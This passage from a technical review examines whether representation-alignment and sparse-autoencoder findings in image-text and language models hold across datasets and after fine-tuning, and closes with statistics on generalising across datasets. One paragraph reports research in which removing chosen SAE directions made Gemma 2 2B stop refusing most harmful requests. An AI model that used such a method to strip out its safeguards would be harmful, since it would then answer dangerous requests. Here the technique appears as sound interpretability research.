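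Averaging an image's captions can raise the score, whereas entering them separately can lower it. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, averaged the embeddings of a COCO image's five captions before looking for neighbours. For the language model Pythia-6.9B, the score with *k* = 10 rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five.

### Separating caption noise from disagreement

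Averaging over an image's captions helps because each caption describes only part of the picture. One person mentions the dog and another the beach, so a language model gives the same scene several different embeddings. An image model always processes the same file for a given COCO scene, so its embedding doesn't vary. A low CKA may therefore mean that the two models arrange scenes differently, or only that a single caption is a noisy description of its scene.

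Kutlu separates the two with a formula:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \text{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}, \qquad A(r) = \frac{\lVert B\rVert}{\lVert B + W/r\rVert}$$

CKA\* is the corrected alignment, which is the CKA computed from each scene's average embedding in the two models. *A* is the reliability of a measurement that averages *r* captions or images. *B* is the covariance of the scene averages (how embeddings vary from one scene to another), *W* is the covariance of the embeddings of one scene's captions, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. If *W* were half of *B*, reliability would be 1/1.5 = 0.67 with one caption and 1/1.1 = 0.91 with five. The formula assumes that a scene's captions vary independently of each other and of any image variation.

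Two captions per scene are enough to estimate these quantities, because the difference between the two captions reflects only caption noise. Kutlu compared DINOv2 with 16 language models on 3,200 COCO images and on 5,000 clips from MSR-VTT, a video collection with about 20 captions per clip. These are the results for the largest model in each of three families and for MiniLM-L6, a small model trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. The raw values use a single caption.

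| Language model | COCO: raw | COCO: reliability | COCO: corrected | MSR-VTT: raw | MSR-VTT: reliability | MSR-VTT: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

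On COCO, each raw CKA value is the product of reliability and corrected alignment, such as 0.606 × 0.672 = 0.407 for Pythia. On MSR-VTT, the product includes another factor of about 0.9, because different frames of a clip also give slightly different embeddings. Raw CKA with DINOv2 is much higher for MiniLM-L6 than for Pythia, but after correction Pythia is slightly ahead on both datasets. MiniLM-L6 had the higher raw values because its embeddings depend less on a caption's wording.

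Kutlu fixed most of the analyses in advance, including predictions about which COCO results would replicate on MSR-VTT. Some did and others did not:

| Result | COCO | MSR-VTT | Same on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 has a higher raw CKA than every 7-billion-parameter model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw CKA falls as Pythia models get larger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower reliability accounts for nearly all of that fall or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
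| Corrected alignment rises as Pythia models get larger | Slightly | No, about flat | No |
| Averaging captions narrows the difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Yes, from 0.147 to 0.063 | No, it grew from 0.070 to 0.080 | No |
| Two captions predict the effect of averaging more, within a preset margin | Not precisely enough | Yes | No |

The disagreement about Pythia and Qwen2.5 comes from how Kutlu defined the result. Averaging raises all the values on MSR-VTT several times over, so the difference between the models can grow even as their ratio moves closer to 1. Pythia's mean value was 1.60 times Qwen2.5's before averaging and 1.19 times after. The ratio on COCO also fell, from 1.53 to 1.11. The prediction test on COCO probably failed because its design was less precise. It used different images for the prediction and the check, whereas the MSR-VTT test used the same clips for both.

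The result about corrected alignment and model size is harder to dismiss. COCO alone suggests that caption noise hides a slow convergence between Pythia and DINOv2, but MSR-VTT does not support that conclusion. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear because the two datasets differ in their images, captioning instructions and number of captions.

The correction accounts for differences between captions of the same scene, but not for what all captioners leave out. On COCO, CKA\* therefore measures alignment with what captions written under COCO's rules usually contain. The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is very low. In an early layer of the smallest Pythia model, it raised CKA from 0.004 to 0.919, a value Kutlu warns against interpreting.

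### How high the scores could be

Two good image models don't agree perfectly, so a perfect score of 1 is too strict a standard for an image model and a language model. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between image models as a ceiling. They used Google's Gemini to write captions of several lengths for ImageNet photographs, and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models using CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and computes the correlation between the two rankings.

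Image-text agreement reached 83–92% of the ceiling when measured by CKA but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. Longer captions raised agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

The two percentages differ because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which embeddings vary most. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the top three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. When the researchers kept only those three directions in each model, RSA was 0.75. RSA fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest, because it counts every ordering of two distances equally. Restoring the other directions also made each model's distances more like those in its complete embeddings, so those directions are not just noise.

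Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and language share a coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine distinctions remain, image-text agreement in RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling, compared with 51–58% for the full ranking. The finding that fixed small neighbourhoods disagree in large collections is solid, but not every score shows coarse agreement and fine disagreement.

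The ceiling depends on how researchers measure it. Two image models given the same image share details that no caption mentions, and two language models given the same caption share its particular wording. On COCO, Kutlu found a median CKA of 0.574 between language models given the same caption and 0.193 when each got a different caption of the same image. Correcting for noise raised the different-caption score to 0.865. A fair ceiling for language models therefore needs different captions and the same correction as the image-text score.

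After correction, the best match for DINOv2 among image models from other families had a CKA of 0.679 on COCO, just 0.007 above the language model Pythia-6.9B. The equivalent gap on MSR-VTT was 0.139. The finding that the language model agrees with DINOv2 almost as well as another image model does therefore did not transfer from COCO to the video collection.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with models trained on image-text pairs. On 1,024 pairs from COCO and from DOCCI, which has long captions, neighbour scores between DINO image models and text embedding models were above 0.3 with *k* = 10. This was higher than the score between CLIP's image and text embeddings, although the DINO and text models had not been trained together. Scores between models of the same kind were around 0.5.

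CLIP's training never directly compares two images or two texts, so CLIP can match images to captions well without arranging the images and the captions in the same way. This may explain its low score. But a model can do both. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer image-text model, had the highest image-text score in the comparison.

Herbst and colleagues also found that, on WIT, an image model and a language model agreed mainly in their later layers, though never most strongly in the final ones. Agreement peaked at 0.143. The language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 in each model preserved most of the agreement. With far fewer, the agreement collapsed. This is compatible with the top three directions that Koepke and colleagues found, because identifying a scene's ten nearest neighbours takes more detail than capturing the broad layout that dominates CKA.

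### Whether better language models still agree more with image models

The convergence claim is mainly about a trend, so a low score today would matter less if scores were still rising. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating benchmark results to agreement with DINOv2 for the 19 language models from the original study, then tested it on 36 newer models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average would have. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, it still predicted agreement to some extent.

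Herbst and colleagues defend the trend and attribute its weakness to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and agreement with an image model was 0.46 on WIT and 0.66 on DOCCI. The DOCCI correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. The trend was also strong for a science test but absent for a mathematics test.

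The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement is still rising among the newest models. Even if it has stopped, the correlation across older and newer models can be positive. Extending their test to DOCCI, with a line fitted only to the older models, would show whether better captions restore the trend. Both studies used 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10 for this question. On one million WIT pairs, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared with *k* = 10 and returned when *k* covered the closest 1%, so any remaining trend is in broad similarity.

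Caption noise also affects the trend, because raw CKA depends on reliability, meaning how consistently a model represents different captions of the same scene. In the BLOOM family, raw CKA on COCO rose with model size, but about two thirds of the rise came from higher reliability. In the Pythia family, raw CKA fell because reliability fell. A change in raw CKA is therefore weak evidence about convergence unless researchers also report each model's reliability.

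Convergence also has theoretical support. Huh and colleagues derived it for an idealised world in which images and texts contain the same information, and they expected agreement to be limited where one contains less than the other. Kutlu reports that Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a related result for models that learn by predicting one view's embedding from another's. Two such models trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two independent observations of the same scene. But ordinary language models learn to predict the next word, which Balestriero and LeCun treat as training on poor views. The proof shows how researchers might train models that converge, but not how far existing models have converged.

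### Repeating a comparison on a second dataset

A researcher who has found that two models agree on COCO can test the claim in five steps:

1. Take the same number of images from COCO and the new dataset. Use one entry per image and average the same number of captions for each.
2. Choose the layers on a separate set of COCO images and keep them for both datasets.
3. Compute CKA, the neighbour score for a small fixed *k*, and the neighbour score for the closest 1%. Repeat with a larger sample if one is available.
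4. Shuffle the pairing to find the chance level on each dataset.
5. Run several other models on the same inputs, including some of the same kind.

In Ciernik and colleagues' tests, a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate CKA on a collection as large as ImageNet. The fifth step matters because a single pair of models gives only one value per dataset. Suppose CLIP and SigLIP have a CKA of 0.80 on COCO and 0.60 on X-rays. If the other pairs also drop by about 0.2, X-rays lower agreement between models in general, and CLIP and SigLIP are as similar relative to other models as they were on COCO. If the other pairs stay at their COCO values, these two models represent X-rays less alike than they represent everyday scenes.

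## Testing whether findings hold after fine-tuning

Most of the tests so far change the data but not the model. When a hospital fine-tunes CLIP on X-rays and then studies it on X-rays, both the model and the data have changed, so a worse score could come from either the new weights or the new images.

### Separating the effect of the weights from the effect of the data

Testing both the base model and the tuned model on the original data and on the task data gives four scores that distinguish between these explanations. In this invented example, each score is the share of variance (*R*²) explained by the same frozen dictionary, which was fitted to the base model's COCO embeddings.

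| Model | COCO | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Tuned | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The scores give three differences:

- *Data effect* (X-rays instead of COCO, in the base model): 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20
- *Model effect* (tuned instead of base, on COCO): 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05
- *Interaction* (the rest of the drop): 0.50 − (0.90 − 0.20 − 0.05) = −0.15

Fine-tuning interacts with the dataset, lowering the score by 0.20 on X-rays but only 0.05 on COCO. An analyst who tested the tuned model only on COCO would miss the larger drop and might declare the dictionary safe to reuse. Comparing only the base model on COCO with the tuned model on X-rays would show a drop of 0.40, and the analyst might blame fine-tuning for all of it, even though the base model already scores 0.20 lower on X-rays than on COCO.

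Any test of a frozen dictionary should also compare each score with that of a new dictionary fitted to the same embeddings.

The design works equally well for other scores, such as the size of the modality gap or the precision of a concept's name. Comparing two models is also easier than comparing two datasets in one respect, because the same photograph can go through both models. A researcher can check without any labels whether a concept is active on the same pictures before and after tuning.

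### Why tuning can move some images more than others

There is a theoretical reason to expect an interaction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simple model that turns an input *x* into features *Bx* and makes its prediction from them with a vector *v*. Each training step changes *B* by a weighted sum over the training inputs *x*ᵢ, so the features of any input *u* change by

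$$\Delta B\,u = \sum_i c_i\, v\,(x_i \cdot u)$$

If *u* is perpendicular to every training input, each *x*ᵢ · *u* is zero, so fine-tuning does not change the features of *u*. But fine-tuning also adjusts *v* to fit the features that did change, so the model makes errors on inputs whose features stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

In real networks, all images pass through the same weights, and the contrast is weaker. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an image network to recognise 17 kinds of animal. Features moved by an average of 0.0188 for new images like those in training, and by 0.0167 for images of other subgroups, such as brown bears instead of black bears. X-rays and COCO photographs differ far more than two species of bear, so the interaction between them could be larger, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

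The amount of movement also depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the final classifier before tuning all the weights, both distances fell to about 0.001. Across ten test sets that differed from the training data, this two-stage method averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Concepts in CLIP before and after prompt-based adaptation

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses an SAE called PatchSAE to compare CLIP's concepts before and after adaptation. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches, 196 in the version the paper uses, and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. PatchSAE decomposes the patch vectors, and a summary vector for the whole image, at the 11th of 12 layers. It has 49,152 directions, which is 64 times the number of coordinates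 in each vector (768), and was trained only on ImageNet. Because it works on patches, it can show where in a picture a concept is active, such as on a dog's nose.

When Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's vectors with PatchSAE's reconstructions, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the reconstructions kept most of the information needed for classification. Removing the directions most often active for a class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random directions had little effect.

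They then checked whether concepts keep their meaning on other data. They searched ImageNet and collections of flowers, pets, food and general objects for the images that most activate a given direction. The top images for one direction showed Christmas-related objects and styles. Another direction responded to hockey and skating, and its top images among the food photographs included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. Among flowers and pets, its average activation was low and its top images had no clear connection to hockey or skating.

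Lim and colleagues conclude that a direction retrieves a consistent concept wherever the dataset contains that concept. Their evidence is a selection of directions with the top images for each, so it has the weaknesses of top examples described earlier. Without labels, unrelated top images could mean either that the dataset lacks the concept or that the direction has lost its meaning on that dataset.

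For the comparison itself, they used MaPLe, a prompt-based method that adds learned tokens to the early layers of both encoders. On each of 11 datasets, MaPLe learned from a few examples of half the classes. Lim and colleagues ran the same images through CLIP and MaPLe, applied PatchSAE to both, and listed the directions most active for each class. They counted a direction as gained if it was low on the list before adaptation and near the top afterwards, and as lost in the opposite case. These are the averages per class for five of the datasets, with accuracy on the classes that MaPLe had trained on:

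| Dataset | Near the top in both | Lost | Gained | Accuracy, CLIP → MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% → 73.8% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.6% → 81.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% |

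Accuracy on flowers rose by 32 percentage points, while the leading concepts hardly changed. In another test, the researchers kept only the top few directions for each class. MaPLe classified more accurately than CLIP with the same number of directions, whichever model the researchers used to select them.

Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from linking existing concepts to new classes. For example, CLIP may already detect a flower's colour and petal shape, and adaptation links that combination to the right name. Some of this linking probably happens through the text encoder, because MaPLe also changes that encoder's output and therefore the class embeddings it compares with images.

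EuroSAT is the main exception. More than a third of the directions ranked near the top after adaptation had ranked low before. Some of these newly prominent directions were specific to a type of land use, whereas general concepts for aerial views were prominent in both models. The support for "existing concepts, new links" is therefore weakest on the dataset with the most notable shift. The EuroSAT gains also did not extend to classes that MaPLe hadn't trained on, where accuracy fell from 62.4% to 55.8%.

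A dictionary fitted to the base model can also miss new concepts, because it can only detect directions it contains. Lim and colleagues addressed this by training a second SAE on MaPLe's vectors, and the results were consistent. But they used the version of MaPLe adapted to ImageNet, where adaptation had changed the leading concepts very little.

MaPLe leaves every weight in CLIP fixed. Lim and colleagues chose it so that they could use one SAE for both CLIP and the adapted model. They left full fine-tuning to future work, so their result does not show that an SAE's dictionary still works when the weights change.

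### When CLIP's weights change

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested a frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) on fully fine-tuned CLIP. They fitted an SAE with 2,048 directions, 16 of them active per image, to the base model's final embeddings of ImageNet. They then fine-tuned the image encoder on ImageNet and applied the same SAE to the new embeddings. Because ImageNet is both the original data and the task data, the change in the score comes only from the change in the model.

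The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with three gentler methods. Overlap is the number of directions active on an image in both models, divided by the number active in either. The last column averages accuracy over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

| Version of CLIP | CKA with base | Unexplained variance | Overlap | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
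| Base | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Average of base and tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on moving embeddings | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty on newly active directions | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

An unexplained variance of 1.28 means that the reconstructions were less accurate than using the average embedding for every image. *R*² fell from 0.78 to −0.28. CKA, which ignores rotations, also fell, to 0.40, so fine-tuning did more than rotate the embedding space.

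Morelli and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as erasing about 80% of the semantic concepts. With 16 active directions per image, an overlap of 0.19 means that about five are shared. Also, when a dictionary no longer fits the model, the directions it activates are poor evidence of what the model has lost.

Another of their results suggests that much survives fine-tuning. They report how well CLIP models tuned on ImageNet classify four other image collections by comparing images with the original text encoder's embeddings of the class names. After ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 86.7% for the base model. Although the SAE can't reconstruct the tuned image embeddings, they still match the original text embeddings well enough to tell most classes apart.

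A model can learn the task without this collapse. A simple penalty on the squared distance each embedding moves kept the unexplained variance at 0.23, and the model was more accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning. This penalty does not use the SAE, so the good fit is independent evidence that a dictionary can still work after the model's weights change. The method in the last row directly discourages an image from activating new directions, so its high overlap is partly by design.

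Concepts can change even when reconstruction stays good. Unexplained variance rose by only 0.01, but an overlap of 0.67 means that about three of the 16 active directions were replaced. A researcher who wants to keep using a particular concept has to check it on the tuned model.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's weights instead of its embeddings and found much smaller changes. The researchers studied attention heads, which move information between patches. Each head has a matrix that determines what it passes on. They used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into output directions ordered by strength, then described each direction with a few words from a large list.

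Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, both by ordinary training and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a small addition to each chosen matrix. The output directions changed very little with either method. The researchers also decomposed the difference between the old and new matrices, and a language model rated most of the resulting directions as relevant to the task, including "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights a stable set of features.

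This is narrower than it sounds. According to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, even the ordinary training changed only two types of attention matrix in the last four of the encoder's 24 layers. Their similarity score also gives most weight to strong directions:

$$\text{Similarity} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n (c_n\,\sigma_n\,\sigma'_n)^2}{\sum_n (\sigma_n\,\sigma'_n)^2}}$$

Here *c*ₙ is the absolute cosine between a matched pair of directions, and *σ*ₙ and *σ*′ₙ are their strengths before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a head has two directions with strengths 3 and 1. If the stronger direction stays the same and a perpendicular direction replaces the weaker one, the score is √(81/82), or about 0.994.

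Small changes can also add up across heads and layers, so stable weights in each head do not guarantee stable embeddings. The result is therefore compatible with the collapse that Morelli and colleagues found after tuning the whole image encoder. Comparing weights requires no test images, so image content can't affect the similarity score, but the comparison also can't show whether tuning affects the model more on X-rays than on kitchen photos.

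Most studies of specialist models test only one of the four combinations of model and data, the specialist model on specialist data. *MedSAE* (2025) fitted an SAE to embeddings from MedCLIP, an image-text model for medicine, and evaluated the concepts on chest X-rays. The most accurate automatic description of a direction, which began with "severe pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs), had an accuracy of 0.82. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports an *R*² of up to 0.941 for medical image models trained without labels, and ten directions recovered 87.8% of the models' performance on downstream tasks.

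These results show that a new dictionary can describe medical embeddings well, but not whether a concept found in CLIP on COCO remains after medical fine-tuning. For satellite images, the most direct evidence about concepts is the EuroSAT comparison, which used prompts. No study appears to have measured all four cells for a medical or satellite image-text model.

### Reusing a base model's dictionary in language models

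Researchers have tested the reuse of SAEs more thoroughly in language models, usually by comparing a base model, which continues text, with a chat model tuned from it to follow instructions. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well on the chat versions. When the researchers replaced the Mistral chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text nearly as well as it did with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model, although the base SAE used more active directions.

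Kissane and colleagues excluded unusually long activation vectors, which made up less than 1% of the total, because the SAEs reconstructed them very badly. Training the Mistral SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the poor reconstruction, whereas training from scratch used 800 million tokens.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base version of Google's first Gemma 2B failed on the chat version, whose weights differ from the base model's by an unusually large amount. Reuse worked much better for Gemma 2 2B. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that inserting reconstructions from a base SAE raised prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. Whether an SAE transfers therefore depends on the particular pair of models, even within one family.

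*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) came close to the two-by-two design with six pairs of base and chat models. Switching the base model's input from web text to chats raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed little change at either step, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

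This comparison lacks a result for the chat model on web text, so the 2–3% combines the model effect with the interaction between model and data. In the X-ray example, if we left out the tuned model on COCO, we would find a data effect of −0.20 and an apparent model effect of −0.20, but we couldn't tell that three quarters of the apparent model effect was specific to X-rays.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active. They tested this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. For each of the base and chat models, they selected the 64 SAE directions that harmful requests activated most compared with harmless ones. Only five directions were in both sets. Removing a combination of the chat model's 64 directions made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, while removing a combination of the base model's 64 had much less effect. A base model's SAE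 can therefore contain the directions behind a new behaviour, but studying the base model alone would have identified the wrong ones.

The chat model's combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction measured directly, so the dictionary left about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the unexplained part could be a concept that the base dictionary lacks.

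*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that activation vectors can stay similar after fine-tuning even when the concepts they represent change. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with at most 2,000 training examples each, and compared activations on held-out examples before and after tuning. On the language inference task, the average cosine similarity between the original and tuned vectors was 0.996 in an early layer and 0.960 in a late one. For the activations of a frozen SAE, the averages were 0.874 and 0.557.

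Both results can be true because when two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.960, their difference is still 28% as long as each vector. A small difference can also push a direction across its cutoff, which turns a concept on or off.

### One dictionary for both models

A frozen base dictionary is biased towards concepts that the base model already had. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models. Each input goes through the base model and the tuned model, giving vectors *x* and *x*′. In the version set out in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning on narrow tasks, the crosscoder computes a single set of activations from the two vectors and then reconstructs each vector with its own directions:

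$$z = \text{BatchTopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(Ex + E'x')\right), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz, \qquad \hat{x}' = D'z$$

*E* and *E*′ are the encoders for the two models. Concept *i* has one activation but two directions, *d*ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ, whose lengths show how much it contributes to each model:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared concept, a value near 1 suggests that only the base model has the concept, and a value near 0 suggests that tuning added it. If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, for example, *R* is 0.9. The ratio depends only on the lengths, so a concept whose direction turned by 90 degrees would still count as shared. For editing or monitoring a model, the cosine between *d*ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ also matters.

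Early crosscoders marked too many concepts as new to the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these errors to the standard sparsity penalty and found that BatchTopK largely fixes the problem. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still describes the length ratio as noisy and proposes learning only the change that fine-tuning makes to certain layers. Every direction therefore describes part of that change, but the method can only compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

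Crosscoders can also reveal features lost in fine-tuning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning a model for reasoning repurposed features it shared with the base model and suppressed features found only in the base model.

A shared dictionary still depends on the data used to fit it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million matched pairs of activations from an equal mix of web text and chats. For CLIP and a version tuned on X-rays, the equivalent would be a mix of COCO images and X-rays. A dictionary fitted to X-rays alone couldn't show whether tuning had damaged CLIP's kitchen concept.

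### How far the language results carry over to image-text models

The methods carry over directly, because an SAE or a crosscoder needs only vectors as input. The encouraging scores are less likely to carry over, because they come from earlier layers than the ones most COCO findings concern. Kissane and colleagues used a middle layer, and Galichin and colleagues tested layers up to about three quarters of the way through each model. PatchSAE also uses a layer before the final embedding. Findings from COCO usually concern CLIP's final embeddings, and Chopra found the largest changes in the latest layer tested.

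The training objective may matter too. Language models usually still learn by predicting the next word when they are fine-tuned to chat, whereas Morelli and colleagues switched CLIP from matching images and texts to classifying images into 1,000 categories. This may partly explain why ordinary fine-tuning ruined their dictionary while most of the language-model dictionaries kept working, but no experiment has isolated the objective's effect.

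Image-text models have two encoders, and researchers often fine-tune only one. If they tune only the image encoder, a finding about captions alone still holds exactly, but a finding about image-caption pairs, such as a bridge score or the modality gap, can change.

Researchers reuse SAEs in language models partly because training new ones takes a lot of compute. Training SAEs for image-text models can take less. Morelli and colleagues needed 56 minutes on one GPU to compute the ImageNet embeddings and 14 minutes to train the SAE. At that speed, a researcher can fit a new dictionary to every fine-tuned version of CLIP and keep the old one to check whether the concepts already named still work.

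## Deciding how far a finding can be claimed to hold

Each of these tests gives a result for one dataset and one model. The claim that a finding "holds on other data" also covers datasets that nobody has tested, so the evidence for it should be counted in datasets rather than images. Ten thousand photographs from a new collection can show precisely what happens in that collection, but they provide only one observation of what happens when the collection changes.

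### From words to datasets

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the same argument about words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose psychologists compare how fast people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, test whether the difference would recur with new participants, and then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. If the 20 nouns happen to be unusually easy, new participants will also read them faster, even if nouns in general are not read faster. Clark argued that the analysis should treat the words, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population.

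Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how much this matters. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as a sample gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that treated both as samples had the weakness of being very conservative when the words differed little from one another or the effect varied little between participants.

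Refitting an SAE to COCO with five random seeds repeats the test without changing the data, much like showing the same 40 words to five groups of participants. Social psychologists knew the general problem. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology*, a history of two crises in their field, quotes Epstein's warning that even a replicable result was unlikely to hold across minor changes in the stimuli.

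In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers and colleagues objected to how researchers had applied Clark's critique. Carefully matching the words in each condition removes much of the bias, because neither condition then has easier words. Running the same photographs through two models has a similar benefit. But matching doesn't show how much an effect varies between datasets, which a transfer test has to measure.

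### Five datasets and a sixth

Suppose researchers test a "dog" direction on five new datasets, each with 1,000 images of dogs and 1,000 other images. The effect is the difference in average activation between the two groups, in standard deviations. The five effects are 0.60, 0.55, 0.20, 0.58 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.49.

If the researchers treat the images as the sample, the standard error of the mean is 0.02 and the 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.53. That interval describes what would happen with new images from the same five datasets. For a claim about other datasets, the relevant variation is between the five effects, whose standard deviation *s* is 0.165. With *m* datasets and a mean effect of *ȳ*, the two useful intervals are

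$$\text{mean: } \bar{y} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad\qquad \text{next dataset: } \bar{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

Here *t* is a multiplier that allows for the small number of datasets, and equals 2.78 for five. The interval for the mean effect over all such datasets is 0.29 to 0.69, and the prediction interval for the effect on a sixth dataset is −0.01 to 0.99. The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the direction responds to dogs on average, but it might not respond to them at all on the next dataset.

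More datasets would shrink the first interval towards zero width, but not the second. If the mean and the standard deviation stayed the same, the intervals would be:

| Number of datasets | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for the next dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.90 | −0.33 to 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.29 to 0.69 | −0.01 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 0.10 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.84 |

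Using ten times as many images per dataset would narrow the image-level interval to 0.48 to 0.50 but hardly change the other two. The image-level test also has the problem that Forster and Dickinson found. If effects varied this much between datasets but averaged zero, a test with a standard error of 0.02 would give a significant result about 60% of the time instead of 5%.

### When the intervals are valid

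The formulas assume that the effects are roughly normally distributed and that the researchers drew the datasets at random from the population they want to describe. Five values are too few to check the first assumption, but these don't look normal. The effect of 0.20 lies 1.76 standard deviations below the mean, and the largest possible distance for any five values is 1.79. The data look more like four similar effects and one exception. If so, finding out what is different about the exceptional dataset matters more than the interval.

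Researchers almost never meet the second assumption. They choose datasets that are well known, easy to download and already labelled, and such datasets can share sources, as LAION and DataComp do. The effects may vary less across these datasets than across unrelated ones, which would make the intervals too narrow. Choosing datasets that are likely to expose a false finding makes for a better test, but the average effect will probably be lower than on a typical dataset. The calculation should exclude COCO, because the researchers first noticed the finding there and its effect is likely to be inflated.

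One solution is to define a population of datasets that researchers can list and sample. For example, they could list the websites that supplied images to LAION, draw 30 at random and treat each site as a dataset. The result would apply to sites in LAION but not to other data, such as X-rays. If no such list exists, it is better to report the effect for every dataset and present the prediction interval as a rough guide to how much the effect varies between datasets.

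Counting passes and failures avoids the normality assumption but still requires randomly drawn datasets. If a finding passes on all five of five such datasets, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 45%, because a finding with that failure rate would pass five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Lowering the limit to 10% requires 29 passes without a failure.

### Whether more datasets are the right remedy

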